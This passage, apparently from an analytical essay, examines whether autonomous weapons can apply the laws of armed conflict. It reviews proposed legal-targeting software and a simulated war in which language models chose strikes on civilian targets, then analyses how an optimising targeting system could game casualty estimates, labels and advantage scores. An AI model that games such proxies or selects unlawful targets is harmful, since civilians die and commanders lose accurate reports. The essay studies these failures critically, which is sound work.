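| Feasible precautions | Calculation to compare options; judgment to reject one as too costly | How much risk or delay to accept |
| Calling off an attack | Calculation for changes someone foresaw; judgment for the rest | The conditions for breaking off |

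### Lists, distances and casualties

A computer can compare coordinates with the no-strike list faster than an analyst can, and it won't skip an entry because it is tired. It can also draw the hazard area and find every listed building inside it. Neither step corrects errors in the list, so at Minab, where American databases were reportedly out of date, even a flawless lookup would have found nothing wrong.

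Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, proposes using stored location data to prevent some of the harm that follows a strike. If an attack on a bridge also cuts off a city's electricity, people may die because they can't call an ambulance. Zając argues that these deaths should count, and that staff could load the locations of essential infrastructure into the weapon, along with restrictions on attacking nearby, because such places rarely move during a war. This would replace a difficult forecast with a simple check, but it would protect only what someone had entered. The weapon couldn't distinguish a hospital's only power line from a minor one unless the database included that information.

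The casualty formula is just as easy to program. Zając describes estimation software as doing "physics, not ethics", which is a fair description of estimating what a blast does to a wall, but not of estimating how many people are behind it. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) describes an American program that estimates the number of non-combatants in an area and can predict their demographics from the types of vehicles there. Because it uses vehicles as a proxy for people, the program could easily undercount families who had fled to the area on foot.

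### Identity and military use

Engineers can measure how often a classifier recognises a tank, although its accuracy may fall when conditions change. Other legal categories depend on what people are doing and why. Civilians, for example, lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under disputed Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is harmful enough, causes the harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other.

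In Vestner's view, an observer can see the first two conditions, but the third is hard to establish because it depends on intent. Vestner expects armed forces that use AI to infer intent from behaviour, much as "signature strikes" target unidentified people whose activities fit a profile. The machine would then check for the profile, so a farmer digging an irrigation ditch by a road at night could match that of someone burying a bomb.

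Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected. Raised hands and a white flag are visible signs of surrender, and Vestner cites trials in which AI identified people who were surrendering. It is much harder to see whether a wounded soldier lying next to a rifle means to use it.

Dual-use status is hard to encode because it can change while the place stays the same. A bridge is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage. Once someone has recorded that a bridge meets this test, software can apply the rules that follow, such as requiring a casualty estimate. If the enemy army then stops using the bridge, it may look the same and its database entry may remain unchanged.

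### Advantage and precautions

Software already ranks targets when the advantage of destroying them is obvious. Aegis, a combat system on American warships, can identify, prioritise and engage many threats by itself, and the advantage of shooting down a missile is that the ship survives. The advantage of destroying a tank on land is less obvious because it depends on the commander's plan.

Zając points out that soldiers often don't know the plan either. A tank crew fires because an enemy tank is dangerous, or because the side that loses fewer tanks will probably win. A machine could count enemy losses and ground gained about as well as the crew could, but senior staff would still have to specify any value the target has beyond the local fight. Whoever decides whether the harm is excessive needs to know that value and form a view on how much harm it can justify.

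Precautions can be partly calculated. Software can compare hundreds of combinations of weapon, aimpoint and time, and pick the one with the lowest casualty estimate. But the law requires only feasible precautions, so someone has to decide when a precaution would add too much risk or delay, or sacrifice too much surprise. Vestner suggests that armed forces could set a threshold. For example, a measure that conflicts sharply with military needs might count as infeasible if its chance of preventing civilian harm is below 20%.

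Suppose two such measures would both hinder an attack. A warning has a 15% chance of saving 50 people, and a change of route has a 25% chance of saving one. The threshold rules out the warning, which would save 7.5 people on average, and keeps the change of route, which would save 0.25. A better formula would include the number of people at risk, but it would also need a rate for trading civilian lives against military disadvantage.

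A weapon can check whether to call off an attack by repeating its estimate several times a second. If its sensors detect someone walking into the hazard area, it can break off. But it can't respond to changes that nobody wrote a condition for. For example, the crew of a rocket launcher might abandon it, and villagers might start stripping it for parts. Or the enemy unit might agree by radio to surrender, which would remove most of the reason for the strike without changing anything the weapon can detect.

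### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech made an early attempt to combine these steps, with US Army funding. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within limits.

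The governor puts each proposed attack through four checks:

1. Is the system certain enough of the target, by a threshold that people set before the mission?
2. Would the attack break any prohibition, such as the one on hitting hospitals? A single violation blocks it.
3. Do the mission's orders require an attack on this kind of target? If not, the system doesn't fire.
4. Is there a weapon and a release point that would keep collateral damage acceptable?

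The fourth check handles proportionality with a table. The governor receives a rating of the target's military necessity from 1 to 5 and sorts the predicted collateral damage into none, low, medium or high. The table permits no damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Since "high" is the top category, the table sets no upper limit on damage at level 5. Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical. They also assume that accurate identification will become possible.

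They tested the governor on a simulated drone and describe two scenarios. In the first, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. That check depended only on the location, so an attack on the same funeral at a roadside grave would have passed it.

In the second scenario, a convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die. It allowed that risk because the table permits limited damage at the necessity rating specified for the convoy in the mission. The governor did not calculate whether destroying the convoy was worth their lives.

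Zając objects that tables like this only move the vagueness, because people then have to argue about what "medium" means instead of what "excessive" means.

The search for a weapon also departs from the rule of precautions. It starts with the most effective weapon, finds its least harmful release point, and tries a less effective weapon only if the result is unacceptable under the table. Suppose a large bomb would cause low collateral damage, and a smaller one would also destroy the target but cause none. If low collateral damage is acceptable, the governor selects the large bomb, although the law requires the attacker to choose the means that minimises civilian harm.

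The governor is more convincing as a veto. If people have already decided what counts as a hospital and how close to one an attack may come, a program can reliably block attacks that break those rules. Adding more prohibitions of this kind can't make the weapon attack more often.

### A model of the whole targeting cycle

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers model a more ambitious design, a weapon that would perform all of a commander's legal tests. The paper appeared in 2022 at COINE, a workshop on norms and ethics in systems of interacting software agents. They want to show that a program could in principle carry out the tests, and they make no claim about whether anyone could build the weapon. They concede that some functions, such as telling combatants from civilians, may still be very difficult.

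In the model, software first lists the possible attacks and predicts the outcomes of each, with probabilities. It scores every outcome for values such as military advantage and civilian life, and averages the scores according to how likely the outcomes are. It then discards attacks that break a weapons treaty or fall short of the commander's goals, and applies three tests to the rest:

- **Proportionality:** the expected harm divided by the military advantage must not exceed a threshold, called *p*.
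- **Minimisation:** the weapon should choose the option for which this ratio is lowest.
- **Choice of target:** if two targets offer a similar advantage, the weapon should choose the one that puts civilians in less danger.

The software tests possible targets and ranks those that remain by military advantage. It repeats the tests as long as the weapon can be recalled, and the attack must be cancelled if an earlier assumption no longer holds.

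Neural networks could supply the predictions and scores, while explicit rules apply the tests. A reviewer could then see exactly which test an attack had failed. But the rules do little more than divide and compare, so most of the difficult questions are about how to set the numbers they receive. Kwik and colleagues give no value for *p*. People would score possible outcomes, and a model would learn to predict those scores, so it would inherit the scorers' disagreements about what a military gain is worth.

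Dividing harm by advantage also requires a scale on which 8 means twice as much as 4. Suppose labellers rate military advantage from 1 to 10. Attack A is expected to cause two casualties for an advantage of 2, and attack B five casualties for an advantage of 8. B has the lower ratio, 0.63 against 1, so the weapon chooses B. If the labellers had rated the same attacks from 11 to 20, with the same gaps between ratings, the advantages would be 12 and 18. The ratios would be 0.17 for A and 0.28 for B, so the weapon would choose A.

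On the original scale, the minimisation test selected the attack with more casualties. Kwik and colleagues use a ratio because the law lets a commander reject a precaution that gives up too much military advantage. But the ratio can also favour a bigger attack than the commander needs.

Coding the published formula for choosing between two targets exactly as written can produce the wrong choice. The formula selects the first target if the two offer similar advantages and attacking the first would cause less harm, and otherwise selects the second. It therefore selects the second target whenever the advantages differ, even if that target is worth less and attacking it would kill more people. A person would understand the intended rule from the surrounding text, but a program would apply the formula literally.

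A newer proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), would have software check each act by an AI agent against machine-readable legal documents that reflect the law in force at that moment. It would also list every agent, which the paper defines to include autonomous weapons, in a register that ties it to a legally responsible person. These measures could help establish whether a weapon had authority to attack and who must answer for the attack. A clause against excessive harm would still need someone to decide what counts as excessive.

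### Changing the law to fit the machine

Vestner expects armed forces to supply the missing numbers, and thinks this will change how they apply the law. An army might decide, for example, that there is no legal doubt about a target once the software is 80% certain. Vestner argues that this threshold could vary with the situation but could never be below 50%, since the attacker would then be more doubtful than certain. Allies that fight together might agree on common figures. Commanders might also use these figures when no AI is involved, because one set of rules is simpler.

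Writing the threshold as a number, which Vestner calls "objectivisation", would make decisions more consistent and easier to check. An outsider can tell more easily whether an army followed its own 80% rule than whether a commander felt enough doubt. But writing a number down doesn't show that it is the right one. The 200-metre rule in the Gotovina case was clear but had no evidence behind it. Vestner acknowledges that governments may also prefer to keep the law vague because it leaves them more freedom.

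### Language models in a simulated war

Language models could avoid the need for explicit formulas because they can read rules in ordinary language and respond to a description of a situation. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested which targets OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 would choose. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

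Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, with ten set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

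Two of the measures count strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. The other two use a fixed casualty figure for each type of target, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, averaged from three real attacks. One of these averages the figures for the strikes a model chose, and the other is based on the worst strike in each simulation.

| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Such strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
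|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

All three models chose some targets that the principle of distinction puts off limits. Only Llama and Gemini differed by a statistically significant amount in the number of civilian strikes. The models did not differ significantly in how often they chose dual-use targets, which can be lawful. The average casualty figure for strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the conflict to 27.7 in the last five. The region made little difference to how often the models struck civilian targets.

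Strikes on civilian targets were a small share of all actions. Six countries each chose three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252, so Llama's 3.47 strikes were about 1.4% of the total and Gemini's 0.90 about 0.4%. Those rates are still alarming for actions such as bombing a refugee camp, because a commander would expect none.

The menu may have encouraged violence, as Drinkall notes, because half the actions on it were strikes. The study also has no human players for comparison. Its casualty measures record which menu items a model picked, but can't show whether it weighed the harm against the military advantage. A strike on a military bunker has no casualty figure, even if the bunker is under a block of flats. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about distinction than about proportionality.

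Drinkall also describes a 2025 test in which Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and checked whether they refused. A model could pass that test and still choose an unlawful target without being ordered to, and Drinkall's simulations can detect that behaviour.

### Can the judgment be encoded?

The strongest opponents of encoding the law think that some of it can't be reduced to data. Heller quotes two of them in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued in 2008 that no sensor would help a robot decide whether an attack is proportionate. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the values of lives and military objectives aren't fixed, and that people partly set them when they make the moral decision.

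Sharkey's point is weaker now that models can combine many kinds of information and discuss what a strike would achieve. Asaro's argument doesn't depend on how capable the machine is, because if the right answer doesn't exist until a responsible person has decided, even a better model can't find it beforehand. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, quoted in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020), describes the practical side of this problem. To learn which attacks are proportionate, a system would need precise labels that "almost cannot exist by design", because the law's vagueness leaves room for context and expert judgment.

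Jensen replies that the law doesn't require a human to make the judgment. In Jensen's reading, the article on precautions requires an analysis, which a machine may perform if it can do so well enough. The Red Cross disagrees, as it does about identification. Jensen relies partly on an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target through bad weather without seeing it. The pilot has to trust the aircraft's systems and the people who approved the target.

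The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who judged the target. But a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed that target before the flight. The example alone doesn't support using a weapon that finds its own targets, because no one has reviewed the particular target it finds. Jensen's argument is also about what the law permits, and it doesn't show that a machine can perform the analysis well.

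Heller concedes that machines will struggle to assess military advantage and whether harm is excessive, but argues that critics compare them with a soldier who doesn't exist. In one of the critics' examples, a mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The critics say a person would understand her fear and see that the children were playing. Heller replies that a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die may well shoot the children.

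Heller also argues that more accurate weapons will cause less incidental harm, so fewer strikes will raise difficult questions of proportionality. This is persuasive when the weapon has the right target, but accuracy doesn't protect someone the weapon has wrongly identified as a target.

Officers and academics disagree about proportionality, which partly supports Heller but doesn't show that a machine would do better. If one tired soldier misreads a scene, another may read it correctly, but a thousand copies of the same software would probably all make the same mistake.

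Michael Schmitt and the military lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher take the more limited position that software can estimate the harm if people set the thresholds conservatively in advance. Heller reports that Schmitt doubted machines would soon be able to make "robust assessments of a strike's likely military advantage". Thurnher suggests that autonomous weapons might suit very valuable targets, for which a commander has fewer concerns about proportionality or can at least put a number on the acceptable harm.

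A low limit is attractive because many of its errors favour civilians. If the limit for a rocket launcher is two casualties and most commanders would accept ten, the weapon will pass up some lawful strikes. But a low limit helps only if the casualty estimate is roughly right. At Hawija, the estimate was zero and dozens of people died. A low limit can also be too high for a worthless target.

Zając gives the most detailed case for encoding only the parts that a machine can calculate. Different people already estimate the harm, assess the advantage and decide what is excessive, so software could estimate the harm and leave the rest to commanders. Before launch, a commander would set the maximum number of casualties that a strike on a specific target could justify. The weapon would estimate the harm on arrival and attack only if the estimate was within that limit. Zając adds that a human pilot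 who wants the strike to go ahead may lower the estimate to fit the limit, whereas software would compare the two without bias.

One risk is that the target loses its value after launch. Zając answers that a pilot or submarine crew out of contact can also act on outdated orders. That answer is good when the crew couldn't have known about the change, but weaker when they could have seen for themselves that, for example, the enemy had abandoned the position.

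This division of labour works best for a target that people have already chosen. For targets that the weapon finds on its own, Zając proposes a "price tag", an acceptable level of civilian harm fixed in advance for each kind of military hardware in a war of attrition. But the military value of the same tank can vary greatly from battle to battle. A commander could set a new level for each battle, and tight limits on area and time would make the right level easier to judge. The level would still depend on the commander's forecast of how the battle would go while the weapon was in the air.

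## Where would an optimiser exploit the gaps?

A commander can set a sensible casualty limit before launch, but the weapon can only compare that limit with an estimate. An attack whose danger is underestimated will score better than an equally dangerous one whose estimate is accurate. A machine that searches for the highest score will therefore tend to find attacks for which the casualty estimate is too low.

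### The problem in symbols

Let *x* stand for a plan: a target, a weapon, an aimpoint and a time. Let Â(*x*) be its estimated military advantage, Ĉ(*x*) its estimated civilian casualties and *k* the casualty cutoff. If engineers treat the cutoff as a hard limit, the machine's task is:

**choose *x* to make Â(*x*) as large as possible, subject to Ĉ(*x*) ≤ *k***

The hats mark estimates. Without its hat, C(*x*) is the number of casualties a commander would expect with accurate information about who is there. If the estimate is too low by *e*, a plan can pass with as many as *k* + *e* expected casualties. If the cutoff is 15 and the estimate is 25 too low, the real limit is 40.

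The machine has no figure for *e*, but *e* affects what it chooses, because an underestimate can turn a forbidden plan into a permitted one. The effect is strongest when the most valuable targets are in crowded places, such as a headquarters in a city centre. Most plans to attack those targets should be rejected under the limit, so an unusually large share of the plans that pass will rest on underestimates. This can happen without the machine trying to deceive anyone. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), which reviews the research on reward hacking (another name for specification gaming), describes the gap as a property of the proxy rather than of the optimiser's intent.

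### Harms missing from the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a machine's objective leaves out some of the features of the world that people care about. In its model, resources are limited, so the machine eventually has to let one feature get worse to improve another.

They proved that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from the objective will have fallen to its lowest possible level. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by reducing that feature slightly and using the freed resources to improve one that the objective includes, so it would not have settled yet.

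A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off without limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one feature missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. In the paper's example, a content recommender optimises for advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not for content diversity or community well-being. Total benefit rises at first, levels off and then falls.

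A targeting score that counts casualties but not damage to the water supply has a similar fault. Suppose two plans have the same casualty estimate, but one scores 71 points and would cut off a town's water, while the other scores 70 and would not. The machine picks the first plan for the extra point, and would do so even if the damage were ten times as bad. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this as accepting arbitrarily large losses in what the objective omits for arbitrarily small gains in what it counts. It also argues that nobody can predict when further optimisation will start to do harm.

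The second theorem is about a machine that pursues one fixed objective indefinitely, so it can't show that a weapon choosing among a few hundred plans for a single strike would do unlimited harm. But the trade-off in the first proof needs only two plans, one of which is slightly better on what the objective measures and much worse on what it omits.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks any two ways of behaving in the opposite order from the true goal. Otherwise, raising the proxy score can't make the real result worse.

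They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the score counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but the score never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the score counts only the attic, it is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if a machine can choose any policy, including policies that act at random with any probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two treats all policies as equal. Random mixtures turn the machine's options into a continuous range, and two scores that weigh anything differently will rank some pair of policies in that range differently.

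The result is more hopeful for a finite list of policies, because an unhackable proxy always exists that distinguishes between some of them without copying the true goal's ranking. But finding that proxy is hard, because checking one requires knowing how the true goal ranks every policy on the list. For targeting, that would require knowing the real harm from each plan, which the estimate was supposed to supply.

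Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They say their definition is arguably too strict, because behaviour that no optimiser is likely to find can make a proxy count as hackable.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test. It starts from ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving, for which the proxy and the true goal are correlated. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it does worse on the true goal than the ordinary behaviour did. For a weapon, the natural baseline would be a human targeting cell that uses the same forms. The test would count a machine as gaming its objective if it killed more civilians than the cell because it searched harder for a good score, but not if it only repeated the cell's mistakes.

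A proxy can look reliable in ordinary use and still fail when a system optimises for it. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a system has three possible outputs with true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst output normally appears only 2% of the time, so average quality is about 0.74 and the proxy seems informative. An optimiser picks the worst output every time because it has the highest proxy score, and quality falls to 0.4.

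Giving a machine more options tends to make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves, from five assumptions, that an optimised agent will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. As the agent gets more tools, the number of ways to combine them grows faster than anyone can add checks, so the share that the evaluation covers falls towards zero. A weapon that chooses among several sensors, routes and warheads could have a smaller version of this problem.

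### Wrong tables and wrong labels

Population tables give staff a reasonable figure when they can't count the people in a building. At the invented site, the table lists the office as empty at night. If a night shift keeps the office as full as it is by day, the true night-time figure is 39, but the estimate is still 14 and passes a cutoff of 15. The estimate makes attacking at night look better than attacking by day (14 against 30) when it is actually worse (39 against 30), so this proxy is hackable even with only two plans to choose from.

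A wrong label can hide even more people. If someone records the block of flats as offices, the night-time estimate for the whole site falls to zero, even though the residents are asleep inside. The same mistake raises the daytime estimate from 30 to 70. A planner that compares the two estimates will choose to strike at night, when the mistake hides the residents.

The boundary between day and night creates another gap. If staff can't assess local habits, the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction sets the default start of night at the end of evening nautical twilight, when the sky is nearly dark. In winter that can be before 6 p.m. The estimate for the site drops from 30 to 14 at that point, although the office workers may still be at their desks. If delay reduces the military advantage, the best-scoring plan is to strike in the first minute of official night.

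People catch such errors because they know how buildings are used. An analyst who sees lit windows in the office or washing on the balconies of the flats can question the entry. The person who labels a building may also have no stake in whether the strike goes ahead.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases, distinguishes reward hacking that exploits a flawed score from hacking that exploits an environment with too few restrictions. An outdated population density is a flaw in the score. If the software that proposes strikes could also edit the building labels, the environment would have too few restrictions.

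### People outside the count

Any harm that isn't given a number, such as harm to passers-by whose presence can't be predicted or harm from a secondary explosion, counts as zero in the machine's formula.

Suppose one plan would harm 12 residents and no passers-by, and another would harm 6 residents and 15 passers-by. An estimate that counts only residents would make the second plan look twice as safe, although it would harm 21 people rather than 12.

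The weapons store at the hypothetical site is a worse case because the objective rewards the explosion that causes the uncounted harm. Setting off the stored arms destroys more of them, which raises the estimated advantage, while the explosion adds nothing to the estimated casualties.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, analysts also leave a building out of the casualty estimate if they judge it to be shielded from the weapon's effects, for example by another structure. One wrong judgment can therefore exclude everyone in the building from the estimate.

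An officer who knows that a store is full of explosives can refuse a strike even if the form allows it. But people also use categories to disregard harm, as officials did when they called the children in Mosul "transient".

### Credit for not looking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early paper on these failures, describes a cleaning robot that might think an office is clean if it closes its eyes. A casualty limit can create a similar incentive. If the limit is 15 and the estimate for a strike is 14, the strike is already allowed, so checking the site again can only block it, for example by revealing a night shift. If the estimate is 16, checking again might bring it within the limit. A machine that gets credit only for completed strikes would do best by rechecking only the plans that fail.

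The limit on the age of imagery supports the legal duty to verify targets, but an 89-day-old image satisfies a 90-day limit as fully as one taken this morning. People usually look again because they have doubts, such as when a commander asks when anyone last saw the building or an analyst worries about who might have moved in. They don't do this reliably, as the 11-second checks in Khan's files show, but a machine wouldn't do it at all unless its designers gave it a reason to.

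Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine a weapon that must reduce the gunfire its sensors detect. It attacks construction sites and fireworks because they are loud. It could also improve its score by moving its microphones away from the fighting. Their white paper uses invented scenarios and gives no evidence of how likely such failures are.

### Harm divided among strikes

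A casualty cutoff sends decisions likely to kill many civilians to a senior officer, but staff apply it to one target at a time. If the cutoff is 15, an attack on a compound with an estimated 30 casualties must go up the chain of command. If staff treat the compound as three targets with estimates of 10 each, the local commander can approve all three, although the expected harm is still 30 casualties. The local commander could also approve fifty strikes with estimates of 10 each, for an expected total of 500 casualties, without referring any of them.

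*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification by Pan and colleagues in which this would be a scope error, because the proxy measures the right thing but over too small an area or too short a time.

Military advantage can be counted more than once, because a commander may value each strike as part of a larger operation. If a program gives each of six strikes the full 100 points for capturing a town, it counts 600 points for one town. It would still compare each strike's casualties with the cutoff separately.

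An officer who approved an attack on a compound in the morning will probably recognise the same compound in the afternoon, and a lawyer can insist on judging the attack as a whole. Memory is a weaker safeguard over a long campaign like the one in Raqqa, where coalition forces largely ignored the accumulated damage.

### Inflated advantage

An advantage score is harder to check than a casualty estimate, because nobody can count advantage after an attack. The score can also determine how much harm the machine may cause. Under a ratio test like the one Kwik and colleagues propose, doubling a target's score doubles the permitted casualties. If the test allows one casualty for every two points, raising the score from 20 to 40 raises the limit from 10 casualties to 20. If the software also decides whether to label a man a fighter or a commander, labelling him a commander raises the score and makes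 more plans acceptable.

Scores can also reward a means as though it were the end. Destroying enemy vehicles matters because it helps to win a battle. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple model, that even a small reward for the means can cause severe misalignment. In its example, staying at the means earns one-twentieth of the reward for reaching the end. But after reaching the end, the machine must wait a very long time for another chance, so staying at the means earns more on average. A weapon rewarded for every vehicle it destroys might likewise keep attacking lorries when it should be helping to take a bridge.

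Colijn and Podar describe a related failure in which a weapon learns to treat the enemy's supplies as valuable targets and then attacks civilian bridges and power plants.

A staff officer in a targeting cell who rates every target as vital has to defend those ratings to a commander who knows the plan. The commander may also notice when losing a tenth depot rated critical makes no difference to the enemy.

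### Favourable views

A confidence threshold should prevent an attack until the evidence as a whole supports the identification, but a program may require only that one score reach, for example, 0.95. Suppose an ordinary lorry has a 2% chance of being scored that high as a rocket launcher from any one viewpoint. If the errors are independent, the chance that it reaches the threshold from at least one of 30 viewpoints is about 45%.

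Consecutive images share many of their errors, so the chance would be lower for a weapon that flies straight past, but it could be much higher for one that steers towards whatever angle raises its score. The experimental Air Force program stayed confident when it misread overhead images, which shows how a weapon seeking high confidence could end up at an angle from which it misreads the target.

An analyst who has seen 29 pictures of a lorry and one that might show a launcher will normally give more weight to the 29, although the Kabul strike showed that people don't always weigh evidence so even-handedly.

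### Selection error

Choosing the lowest of many casualty estimates can produce an underestimate even if the estimates are right on average and contain no exploitable mistake. Suppose a planner compares 20 ways to attack a target. Each would cause 20 casualties, and each estimate has a standard error of 5, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 15 and 25. A planner that picks the lowest estimate, as a simple reading of the precautions rule suggests, would report about 10.7 expected casualties on average, well below a cutoff of 15, for a strike that would cause 20.

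| Plans compared | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one estimate is 15 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 16% |
| 5 | 14.2 | 58% |
| 20 | 10.7 | 97% |
| 100 | 7.5 | Over 99.9% |

All the plans in the table are equally harmful, so comparing more of them only makes the chosen one look safer. Re-estimating one plan's harm and keeping the lowest estimate has the same effect if the errors are independent.

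*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem. People who choose the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even when the estimates are unbiased. In the paper's example, quoted in the reference article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, but the highest estimate averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero. A human planner comparing three of the plans above would have the same problem on a smaller scale, with a lowest estimate of about 15.8.

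The cutoff causes selection error by itself. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates that if an option is really one standard error on the wrong side of a threshold but is accepted anyway, its estimate is off by about 1.53 standard errors on average. Of the plans above, those that pass would have an average estimate of about 12.4 casualties. A planner that ignores small differences in casualties and picks the most valuable plan within the limit would still use an estimate that is, on average, more than seven casualties too low.

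The expected disappointment falls as the plans' true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their paper. If one plan would cause 2 casualties and the others 20, the lowest estimate will nearly always belong to the safest plan.

The example also assumes independent errors. If all 20 plans use the same population figure for the flats, their estimates will tend to be wrong in the same direction. When three-quarters of the variance is shared, the lowest estimate averages about 15.3 instead of 10.7. That reduces the selection error, but comparing the plans can't reveal a mistake they all share.

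Estimates of military advantage have the same problem in the other direction, since the plan with the highest score is likely to be overrated. Statistical corrections exist, but *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best one depends on what the decision-maker wants to know.

### What different machines can reach

A machine's ability to exploit these gaps depends on how it makes choices. A system with fixed rules applies the procedure to whatever target it receives. A planner searches through many plans and picks the one with the best score. A trained policy has adjusted its behaviour over many practice runs to score higher, and its designers may not know exactly what it has learned.

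Suppose there are 100 equally valuable depots, each next to a block of flats, and the database wrongly lists two of the blocks as offices. At night, when the flats are full, the civilian casualty estimate is zero for the depots beside those two blocks and 14 for the other 98. A system that checks one depot at random against a cutoff of 10 has a 2% chance of approving a strike. A planner that can choose any depot will find one of the two with a zero estimate every time.

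| Gap | Rule-follower | Searching planner | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tables and labels | Meets them by chance | Picks places and times where they lower the estimate | Can learn to do the same, or to change labels if it has access |
| Uncounted people | Meets them by chance | Favours plans that move harm outside the count | Can learn to do the same |
| Not looking | No, if its checks are fixed | Only if it decides when to look | Yes, if looking costs it reward |
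| Divided harm | Only if people divide the target | Yes, if it plans several strikes | Yes, if its training covers several strikes |
| Inflated advantage | Uses the score it receives | Picks overrated targets | Can also learn to raise the score if its actions affect it |
| Favourable views | By chance, on a fixed route | Yes, if it plans its route by the score | Yes, if it controls its own movement |
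| Selection error | Through the cutoff only | Yes, and more with every plan it adds | Mainly for errors that repeat in training |

A limited search can be safer than a thorough one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for a theoretical model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a simply specified proxy causes catastrophe, whereas a less capable agent can still do useful work with a similar proxy. The model is far more general than a targeting program, but the 100 depots show the same pattern on a small scale, because a planner that checks only three of them will probably miss both wrong labels.

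A trained policy can exploit the widest range of gaps because nobody has to list its options in advance. It can learn to exploit one only if doing so earns reward during training. The policy gains nothing by hiding people from the casualty estimate if the simulator counts simulated deaths instead of using that estimate. But if the simulator uses the same population tables as the weapon, the policy can learn to rely on their errors, and a test in that simulator will show low casualties.

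Early results may also be misleading. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high proxy scores correlate with real quality early in training, but the correlation breaks down as the model moves into unfamiliar conditions. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which real performance rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

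Language models can also learn to game the written part of a procedure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with a reward based on surface features of its answers. The answers became wordier and more noncommittal, with more citations and jargon. They scored higher but were no more correct. A model rewarded for writing proportionality assessments that reviewers find thorough could learn the same style, and the commander would then get more legal language but no better judgment about the strike.

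## What has happened when targeting was driven by a measure?

Armed forces have rewarded soldiers for measurable results, and some soldiers raised the numbers in ways their commanders didn't want. These cases are the closest evidence of how a targeting measure can go wrong in a war. The evidence about machines comes mostly from games, simulators and programming tests, which are further from a battlefield but let researchers see how a system got its score.

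### Body counts in Vietnam

The Vietnam War had no clear front line, so American commanders could not measure progress by the ground they held. General William Westmoreland, who led American forces there from 1964 to 1968, tried to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. The body count, the reported number of enemy dead, became a main measure of success, and officers' careers could depend on it.

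Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam and published their answers in *The War Managers* (1977). Only 2% thought the body count was a sound way to measure progress, and 61% said that units often inflated it. Some of the inflation was only on paper, such as invented bodies or bodies counted twice. Counting dead civilians as guerrillas was more dangerous, because a unit could then raise its count by killing more civilians.

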